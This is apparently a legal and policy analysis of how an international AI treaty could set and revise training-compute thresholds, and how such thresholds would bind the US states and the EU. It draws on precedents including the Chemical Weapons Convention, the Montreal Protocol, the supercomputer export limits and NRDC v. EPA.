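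The disadvantage of a single threshold is that it has to serve several purposes. A threshold of 10^24 would cover the distiller but also many harmless models, and it would be harder to enforce because smaller data centres are harder to find. A threshold of 10^26 would avoid both problems but would not cover the distiller.

#### Two tiers

With two thresholds, governments could ask for information at the lower one and impose the full duties at the higher one. Scher and colleagues want to monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP partly to learn how quickly algorithms are improving, which would help set the limits.

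A treaty built around existing laws might require notification above 10^25 and full duties above 10^26. The EU already requires more than this. The United States would need a new duty to notify, since none of the state laws requires developers to report passing a compute threshold. The conglomerate would have to notify but would have no other duties under the treaty.

Another version would require basic duties above 10^26 operations and full duties above 10^27. The start-up could then keep its lighter treatment. A developer above 10^27 would have full duties whatever its revenue. This is easier to justify because a training run of that size costs about $1.4 billion at the prices used earlier. That cost will fall, so the upper threshold would become a weaker sign of wealth.

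The main drawback of either version is complexity. Countries would have to agree on two numbers and on which duties belong to each tier. Developers in the lower tier would also have to do paperwork for models that may turn out to be harmless.

#### A number with national designation below it

The treaty could set one threshold and also require each party to be able to cover individual models below it, as the European Commission can. This would be the most direct way to deal with the distiller. If tests showed that its model was as dangerous as one trained with 10^26 operations, a government could cover that model without lowering the threshold for everyone else.

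But governments might not use the power of designation, and the Commission does not appear to have done so yet. A government might be especially reluctant to designate a national champion, and other governments would find favouritism hard to prove. The treaty could let any party ask another to examine a model and publish its reasons. The three American states have no power of designation, so Congress or their legislatures would have to create it. Developers below the threshold would also be less certain that they were exempt than they would be under a numerical threshold alone.

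#### A common counting method with national numbers

The least demanding option would be to standardise how countries count compute and let each choose its own threshold. The standard would specify which training stages count, how to treat synthetic data and distillation, how to convert between levels of numerical precision, and who counts the original compute of a modified model. Safety institutes could draft it, since Scholefield and colleagues have already proposed giving them that task.

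With a shared method for counting compute, the EU could keep its threshold of 10^25 operations and the states could keep theirs of 10^26, while developers would need only one calculation for each model. New York's new AI office could probably adopt much of the method by rule, but California's Department of Technology could only recommend it to the Legislature. The method would also make later negotiations easier, because 10^26 would mean the same thing everywhere.

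However, this option alone does not limit how high a country can set its threshold. A country could adopt the common method and set its threshold at 10^28, which might exempt every developer it has. To prevent this, the treaty would need to cap national thresholds, and that cap would itself be a treaty threshold.

The counting method is worth including in any treaty, because the other three options depend on it. A treaty that combined it with tiers at 10^26 and 10^27 would require few changes to the numbers in existing laws, but it would be much weaker than most treaty proposals. Its upper tier would begin at a thousand times the compute at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, and its duties would not stop anyone from training a larger model. Finke points out that even a strict cap would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models below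 it.

### How a treaty would bind the American states

If the United States ratified a treaty with a lower threshold than California's, ratification alone would almost certainly not change California's threshold. Under Article VI of the US Constitution, treaties are part of the "supreme Law of the Land" and override conflicting state law. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court distinguished treaties that take effect as domestic law on their own from those that first need legislation from Congress.

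A treaty can commit the United States to act without giving its courts a rule they can apply. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of José Medellín, who was on death row in Texas, and about fifty other Mexicans, because the authorities had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. In the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with that court's decisions. The US Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that this promise committed the United States to act through its political branches but did not bind the Texas courts. It also held that President George W. Bush could not make the promise binding on those courts by ordering them to comply, and Texas later executed Medellín.

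Lawyers call a treaty "self-executing" if American courts can apply it directly. Other treaties need an act of Congress first. The published AI treaty drafts look like the second kind, because in them governments promise to make rules for developers. In Miotti's draft, each country "undertakes" to prohibit or regulate AI systems, the same verb as in the UN Charter. In the MIRI draft, each party "agrees to ban and prohibit" training above the draft's limits.

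Even a self-executing treaty would not change what SB 53 requires. The supremacy rule sets aside state laws that conflict with a treaty, but California allows the start-up to write a safety framework without requiring one. Striking down SB 53 would only remove duties. The United States would be in breach of the treaty, and under international law it could not use its constitutional arrangements as an excuse, but no court could impose the missing duties on the start-up.

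Congress would therefore have to pass a law applying the treaty threshold directly to developers. Scher and colleagues give two precedents. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in 1998 to apply that treaty to American companies and individuals, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals.

Congress has ample power to do this. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court allowed it to implement a treaty on migratory birds even if the subject would otherwise have belonged to the states. Congress could also rely on its power over interstate commerce, since developers sell frontier models nationwide. It would need to word the law carefully, though. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court refused to apply the chemical weapons law to a woman who had tried to poison a rival with small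 amounts of chemicals, because Congress hadn't clearly said that the law covered such local crimes. A clear numerical threshold would reduce the risk of a court reading the new law too narrowly.

Congress could not, however, order California and New York to change their thresholds. The Supreme Court has held, most recently in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), that Congress can't command state legislatures to pass or keep particular laws. Congress can instead regulate developers itself, offer the states money or override their laws.

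A federal law could treat the treaty threshold as a minimum and let states go further. New York could then cover smaller models, or add its own duties for developers above the threshold. Congress could instead make the federal rules exclusive, and the bills of 2026 suggest that it might. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws, as both House texts would to varying degrees. If the federal rules were exclusive, the state thresholds would no longer matter for the treaty, and the federal law would have to cover every developer that the treaty did. The FRONTIER Act as drafted would not, because its upper tiers depend on revenue and spending.

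The need for a statute also affects how the United States might join. A formal treaty requires the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. For trade agreements, presidents have often instead had both houses approve the agreement by ordinary legislation. One act could both approve an AI agreement and apply its threshold to developers. The act would need only a majority in the House, but usually 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

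### How a treaty would bind the EU

The EU can join treaties in its own name. Under Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, agreements it concludes bind its institutions and its member states. The Council authorises negotiations and concludes agreements, and the European Parliament would have to consent to any that affected the AI Act.

Only the EU can make an international commitment that could affect common EU rules or alter their scope. A treaty threshold for commercial models would probably be such a commitment, so France could not agree to 10^26 on its own while the AI Act used 10^25. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, so a treaty that also covered military laboratories would probably need both the EU and its members as parties. Only states can sign Miotti's draft, so it would need a provision admitting the EU, like those in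 the ozone treaties.

A treaty that the EU has concluded ranks above its ordinary legislation, and courts must interpret the AI Act consistently with it as far as possible. Interpretation would help with vague terms, but courts couldn't read 10^25 as 10^24. The EU would have to amend the Act to lower that number, to cover unreleased models, or to prevent rebuttals above the treaty threshold.

The Commission can amend the number in the Act's compute threshold by delegated act, but only to reflect the state of the art. If it changed the number only because a treaty required 10^24, a provider could challenge the change in the EU's courts. Parliament and the Council could avoid this problem by writing the treaty threshold into the Act when they approved the treaty.

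## Keeping a treaty threshold and national thresholds in step

Governments that agreed on a treaty threshold would have to revise it as training runs grew and methods improved. Each country would then have to update its own threshold to match, and national laws differ in who can do that and how quickly.

| Law | Who can change the number | By what act | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | the Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | delegated act | usually three to six months after adoption, plus time for drafting and consultation |
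| California, SB 53 | the Legislature | new statute | normally on 1 January after the bill passes |
| New York, RAISE Act | the Legislature | new statute | on the date the statute sets |
| Illinois, SB 315 | the General Assembly | new statute | on the date the statute sets |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | the government | amended decree | probably a few months |
| FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it | an Under Secretary of Commerce, who could only raise it | regulation | at least 180 days after publication |

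### The Chemical Weapons Convention: approval unless a party objects

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex that lists the chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection. The list ages because chemists can make new poisons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, an ordinary amendment needs a special conference, the votes of a majority of all parties with none against, and ratification by every party that voted for it. A change to the list of chemicals follows a simpler procedure:

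1. A party sends its proposal to the Director-General, who runs the convention's secretariat and has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The Executive Council, a smaller body of elected members, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend adopting or rejecting it.
3. The parties have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands.
4. An approved change takes effect for every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

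If the first two periods overlap, the procedure takes about a year. A single objection sends the proposal to the next session of the full conference, but the objecting party can't veto the proposal or exempt itself from the result.

The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) documents one such change. On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to the convention's list, after someone used an unlisted one in Salisbury, England. The Council recommended adoption 90 days later, but then a party objected. Russia's separate proposal also met an objection, and Russia revised it after talks with the other three countries. The conference adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019, more than 13 months after the first was made. Under the 180-day rule, the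 changes were due to enter into force in mid-2020, but the Canadian document gives 5 February 2021 as the date for Canada.

Parties would be even less likely to let a change to a compute threshold pass without objection, because a cut from 10^26 to 10^25 would impose costs on identifiable companies. The fallback, which lets the conference decide without a new round of ratification, is therefore the more useful part of the procedure. An AI treaty should also state that the simpler procedure applies to the threshold. Article XV limits most annex changes to "administrative or technical" matters but exempts the list of chemicals from that limit. Without a similar exemption, a government could argue that a tenfold cut was political and needed a full amendment.

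### The Montreal Protocol: a vote that binds every party

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Paragraph 9 of the protocol's *Article 2*, published by the UN Environment Programme, lets the parties "adjust" these limits based on expert assessments. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it. The parties try to reach consensus and, if they fail, can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority. That majority must include most of the voting developing countries with special terms under the protocol and most of the other voting countries. The new limit normally takes effect six months after the official notice and binds all parties, including those that voted against it.

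The parties have used this power repeatedly. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from 1992, 1995 and 1997, among others. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), most of the adjustments agreed on 7 December 1995 came into force for all parties eight months later, on 5 August 1996. Most of the legislatures in the table could not act that quickly.

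Only a few countries have developers near the frontier, so a simple two-thirds vote would let countries without any set the threshold for the United States and China. Neither country would be likely to join on those terms. An AI treaty could instead require a double majority, meaning a majority among the countries with large developers and another among the rest.

Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol can only change the limits on chemicals it already controls. Adding a new chemical requires the slower amendment procedure. By analogy, a vote could move a treaty threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, but replacing training compute with a capability test would need a new agreement.

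### The supercomputer limit: seven revisions and a new unit

In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. It set the limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Training compute is not a speed, but ordinary computers kept catching up with the export limit much as ordinary models catch up with a compute threshold. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, counts seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold. Between August 2000 and January 2002 alone, it rose from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. Training compute that grows fourfold a year rises a thousandfold in five years, so a compute threshold could need revising even more often.

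The United States was supposed to coordinate the limit with its allies through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum that then had 33 members and decided by consensus. But the United States made the last of these increases alone, while the other members stayed at 28,000. The increase gave American exporters an advantage over their competitors, and State Department officials told GAO that acting alone could make later agreements harder to reach. Such a step would breach a binding treaty, but governments would feel the same commercial pressure to take it.

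The evidence for the increase was also poor. A 1998 law required the President to justify each change to Congress. To justify this one, the President predicted that powerful new servers would be widely available in early 2002 and named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted the companies and found that only one was making them by May. Officials had relied on information from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase. The Commerce Department rejected the criticism and said its review had been thorough. A treaty body that relies on developers' forecasts to set a threshold could make the same mistake.

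By then the unit itself was out of date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the US export control agency, explains that MTOPS included operations on short numbers. Cheap chips had become very good at these, so the measure overstated their scientific power by up to a factor of two. It also failed to separate clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, specialised machines with greater military value. The new unit, the weighted teraflop, counts only 64-bit floating-point operations, in trillions per second, and gives vector processors more weight:

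adjusted performance = 64-bit speed × 0.9 for vector processors, or × 0.3 for others

The new limit was 0.75, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion. The change of unit also loosened the policy. No computer newly needed a licence, some no longer needed one, and the agency expected applications to fall by about 90 percent over six months.

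People had been suggesting replacements for MTOPS since 1999, but the United States did not adopt one until April 2006. Even then, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President's report to Congress did not fully meet the legal requirements. Training compute could also become obsolete if total operations stop tracking what models can do, so a treaty needs a procedure for changing the measure as well as the number.

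Secondary numbers are easy to forget when a main threshold changes. One clause in the export rules exempted sales of controlled computers at or below 500 MTOPS from a duty to notify Congress. From 1998 the control limit was 2,000 MTOPS, so the exemption applied to nothing, but officials "repeatedly overlooked" it until 2006. The EU's 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models is also a secondary number, and it will not change when the Commission changes the 10^25 threshold.

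The United States was often slow to apply increases agreed at Wassenaar. Members raised the limit in December 2009, but the President's report to Congress is dated 7 February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. They agreed another increase in 2015, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) put into effect in September 2016. During these delays American rules were stricter than the agreement required, so they did not breach it.

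### Why an American court may not enforce a treaty body's decision

A treaty body's later vote, like the treaty itself, can bind the United States internationally without changing the law for American companies. The leading case is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol banned it in developed countries from 2005, except for "critical uses" to the extent that the parties "decide to permit" them. In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for these uses, of which 7,659 could be newly produced. They also said governments should take existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full 7,659 tonnes. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC),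 an environmental group, sued because it thought the stocks were large enough to require a lower figure.

The D.C. Circuit ruled that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act, so NRDC would have lost even if EPA had ignored them. The protocol left some details open, with only an "agreement to agree" on them, and the decisions later filled them in. If such decisions were law, the court reasoned, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, or let it amend a treaty without the Senate. The court avoided deciding whether that would be unconstitutional by treating the decisions as political commitments. It gave the example of a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel. If the three countries' representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, the court said, nobody would think American law had changed.

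Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a blog post from the following week, observed that the passage on delegation interested international lawyers most. That passage also matters most for AI. If a treaty covered models above "the threshold the parties decide", a later vote for 10^25 would be much like the decisions on methyl bromide. A developer with a model at 4 × 10^25 could ignore the vote until American lawmakers or regulators acted on it.

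The ruling leaves open a way to avoid the problem. Congress had defined the protocol to include adjustments under Article 2(9). Both sides agreed that the decisions in this case were not adjustments, so the court didn't rule on whether adjustments are enforceable.

Congress has handled later changes to the Montreal Protocol in two ways. After the parties adjusted the methyl bromide schedule in 1997, Congress told EPA to follow the protocol "as in effect on October 21, 1998", which excluded future changes. But *Title 42* of the U.S. Code also requires EPA to issue a faster schedule whenever the parties tighten the protocol's controls beyond those in the Clean Air Act. Another section of the Code provides that the stricter provision governs where the Act and the protocol conflict. A company's duty then comes from an EPA rule made under an American statute, which is a safer basis for an AI threshold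 than the treaty body's vote alone.

EU courts have been more willing to apply such decisions. In *Sevince* (1990), the Court of Justice treated decisions of a council set up by an agreement with Turkey as part of EU law.

### Raising and lowering the treaty threshold

Suppose a treaty sets a minimum standard at 10^26 operations, and the United States relies on its state laws to meet it. Assume also that the treaty permits the states' revenue test, so that only the compute threshold is at issue. On 1 March 2028, the treaty body votes to change the threshold with six months' notice, so the new threshold applies from 1 September.

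If the body raises the threshold to 10^27, no government has to change its law. The treaty would no longer cover a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, but all four laws still would. Governments may raise their own thresholds to match, but not before 1 September, because the old minimum applies until then. South Korea could amend its decree over the summer, with effect from 1 September. The Commission could adopt a delegated act in June, which would take effect between September and December if neither Parliament nor the Council objected. California's new threshold would normally take effect on 1 January 2029 at the earliest.

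If the body instead lowers the threshold to 10^25, the same delays have legal consequences:

- **The EU** already uses 10^25, so its number complies, although it could no longer accept rebuttals unless the treaty allowed them.
- **South Korea** has six months to amend its decree, which is probably enough.
- **California** could add the change to a bill already before the Legislature, pass it by the end of August and apply it from 1 January 2029, four months late. If legislators waited for the Department of Technology's next yearly report, due by 1 January 2029, the change would normally start on 1 January 2030, 16 months late.
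- **New York** would be more than six months late if it kept to the timetable of the first RAISE Act, which the Legislature passed in June and the Governor signed in December, to take effect 90 days later. The new number would apply from March 2029.

| Jurisdiction | Threshold in March 2028 | Treaty raised to 10^27 | Treaty lowered to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^25 | complies | complies, apart from rebuttals |
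| South Korea | 10^26 | complies | probably complies in time |
| California | 10^26 | complies | 4 to 16 months late |
| New York | 10^26 | complies | more than 6 months late |

If the treaty threshold were lowered and California were slow to follow, a developer there with a model between the two thresholds, say at 4 × 10^25 operations, would have no duties under state law, and the United States would be in breach of the treaty. If the treaty threshold were raised, a slow legislature would only leave developers with more duties than the treaty requires. The Montreal Protocol expressly allows such stricter rules.

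A law that follows every increase in the treaty threshold loses its safety margin. If the EU had moved to 10^27 and the treaty body then chose 10^25, the Commission would need perhaps three months to prepare a delegated act and another three to six for objections, so it could easily miss a six-month deadline. The problem would be worse under the FRONTIER Act, because only Congress could reverse an increase.

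The treaty body could address this by giving longer notice for cuts than for increases, but a lower threshold might then be out of date before it took effect. California would need 22 months' notice, from March 2028 to January 2030, to act on its yearly report. If training efficiency doubles every 16 months, as the Reason Foundation estimates, a capability that took 10^25 operations at the time of the vote would take only about 4 × 10^24 by January 2030, which is below the new threshold.

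### Ways to shorten the delay

#### National laws that refer to the treaty number

A state could define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, "or the treaty threshold, if lower". If California did this, its threshold would fall to 10^25 on 1 September 2028 without a vote by the Legislature. The Legislature would still have to approve any increase above 10^26.

The main objection is that legislators would give up control over whom their law covers. California's legislators refused to let even their own Attorney General change the definitions, so they are unlikely to give that power to foreign diplomats. State courts have sometimes stopped legislatures from adopting another body's future rules in advance, and a federal law that did so would face the concerns about delegation raised in the methyl bromide case.

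Developers would also have less legal certainty. They could not find the current threshold in the statute, and lowering it might bring a developer under the law halfway through a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations. A state could reduce these problems by officially publishing the current threshold and applying a lower one only to training runs that start after it takes effect.

Congress could have an agency put the treaty body's decisions into effect, as it did with EPA. The Commerce Secretary would have to lower the federal threshold by regulation within a fixed period after the treaty body's vote. Courts could review the regulation, and Congress could overturn it. This would take some months longer than an automatic change but much less time than a new statute. It is probably the strongest option for the United States.

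#### Reviews on a fixed calendar

Regular reviews leave the decision with legislators and tell developers when a change might come. They would work better if the treaty body timed its meetings to fit them. If it voted each November, California's Department of Technology could take the result into account in its report due by 1 January, and the Legislature could change the law for the following January. Fourteen months' notice would then be enough, instead of 22.

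But a review may not lead to a change. Orrick points out that California's yearly reports don't guarantee that its thresholds will keep pace with training techniques. Similarly, the European Commission has considered an update but hasn't committed to one. Reviews also give companies a regular chance to lobby, and the supercomputer limit shows that officials may accept an industry forecast without checking it.

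#### A threshold relative to the largest training run

Erben and colleagues suggested that the EU could tie its threshold to the largest known training runs. A treaty could do the same:

threshold = 0.1 × compute of the largest known training run

Grok 4's training run is the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold would be a tenth of that, or 5 × 10^25. A new record of 5 × 10^27 would raise the threshold to 5 × 10^26. If national laws used the same formula, their thresholds would change with the treaty's.

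Such a threshold can only rise, unless someone corrects a record downwards. A developer that plans to stay below it would therefore not become covered because of a competitor's later run. But the formula would stop covering some models that had not become any safer. For example, it would exclude a model trained with 10^26 operations as soon as a rival used more than 10^27. It would also ignore better algorithms.

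The result also depends on what developers disclose. If a company had secretly completed a run of 5 × 10^27, the published threshold would be ten times lower than the formula intends. A company could also raise the threshold for everyone by exaggerating its compute. Relying on disclosure fits badly with SB 53, which tells the Department of Technology to favour definitions that outsiders can check. Developers could report their largest runs to regulators in confidence, and the treaty body could publish one verified figure a year.

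Legislators would still have less control, because the law's coverage would depend on the largest company's investment plans. They could add a ceiling to the threshold so that, for example, models above 10^26 were always covered. But at present rates of growth, the formula would soon reach that ceiling, and the threshold would again be a fixed number.

#### Designation by name

Designation can be faster than changing the threshold. If tests in April 2028 showed that a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations was dangerous, a regulator with this power could bring it under the law within weeks, while California and New York were still amending their statutes. The treaty could require every party to have this power for the period between a vote and the change in national law.

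A developer can't know before training whether a regulator will designate its model. If the developer has already published the parameters, no one can recall the copies after designation. Legislators may also hesitate to let officials single out companies, so designation would need published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal.

National regulators are better placed to do this than the treaty body. An international decision against a particular American company would face the same obstacle in US courts as the methyl bromide decisions, and it could also be slow. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than 13 months to add the chemicals that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands had proposed. A leading AI developer usually replaces its best model in that time.
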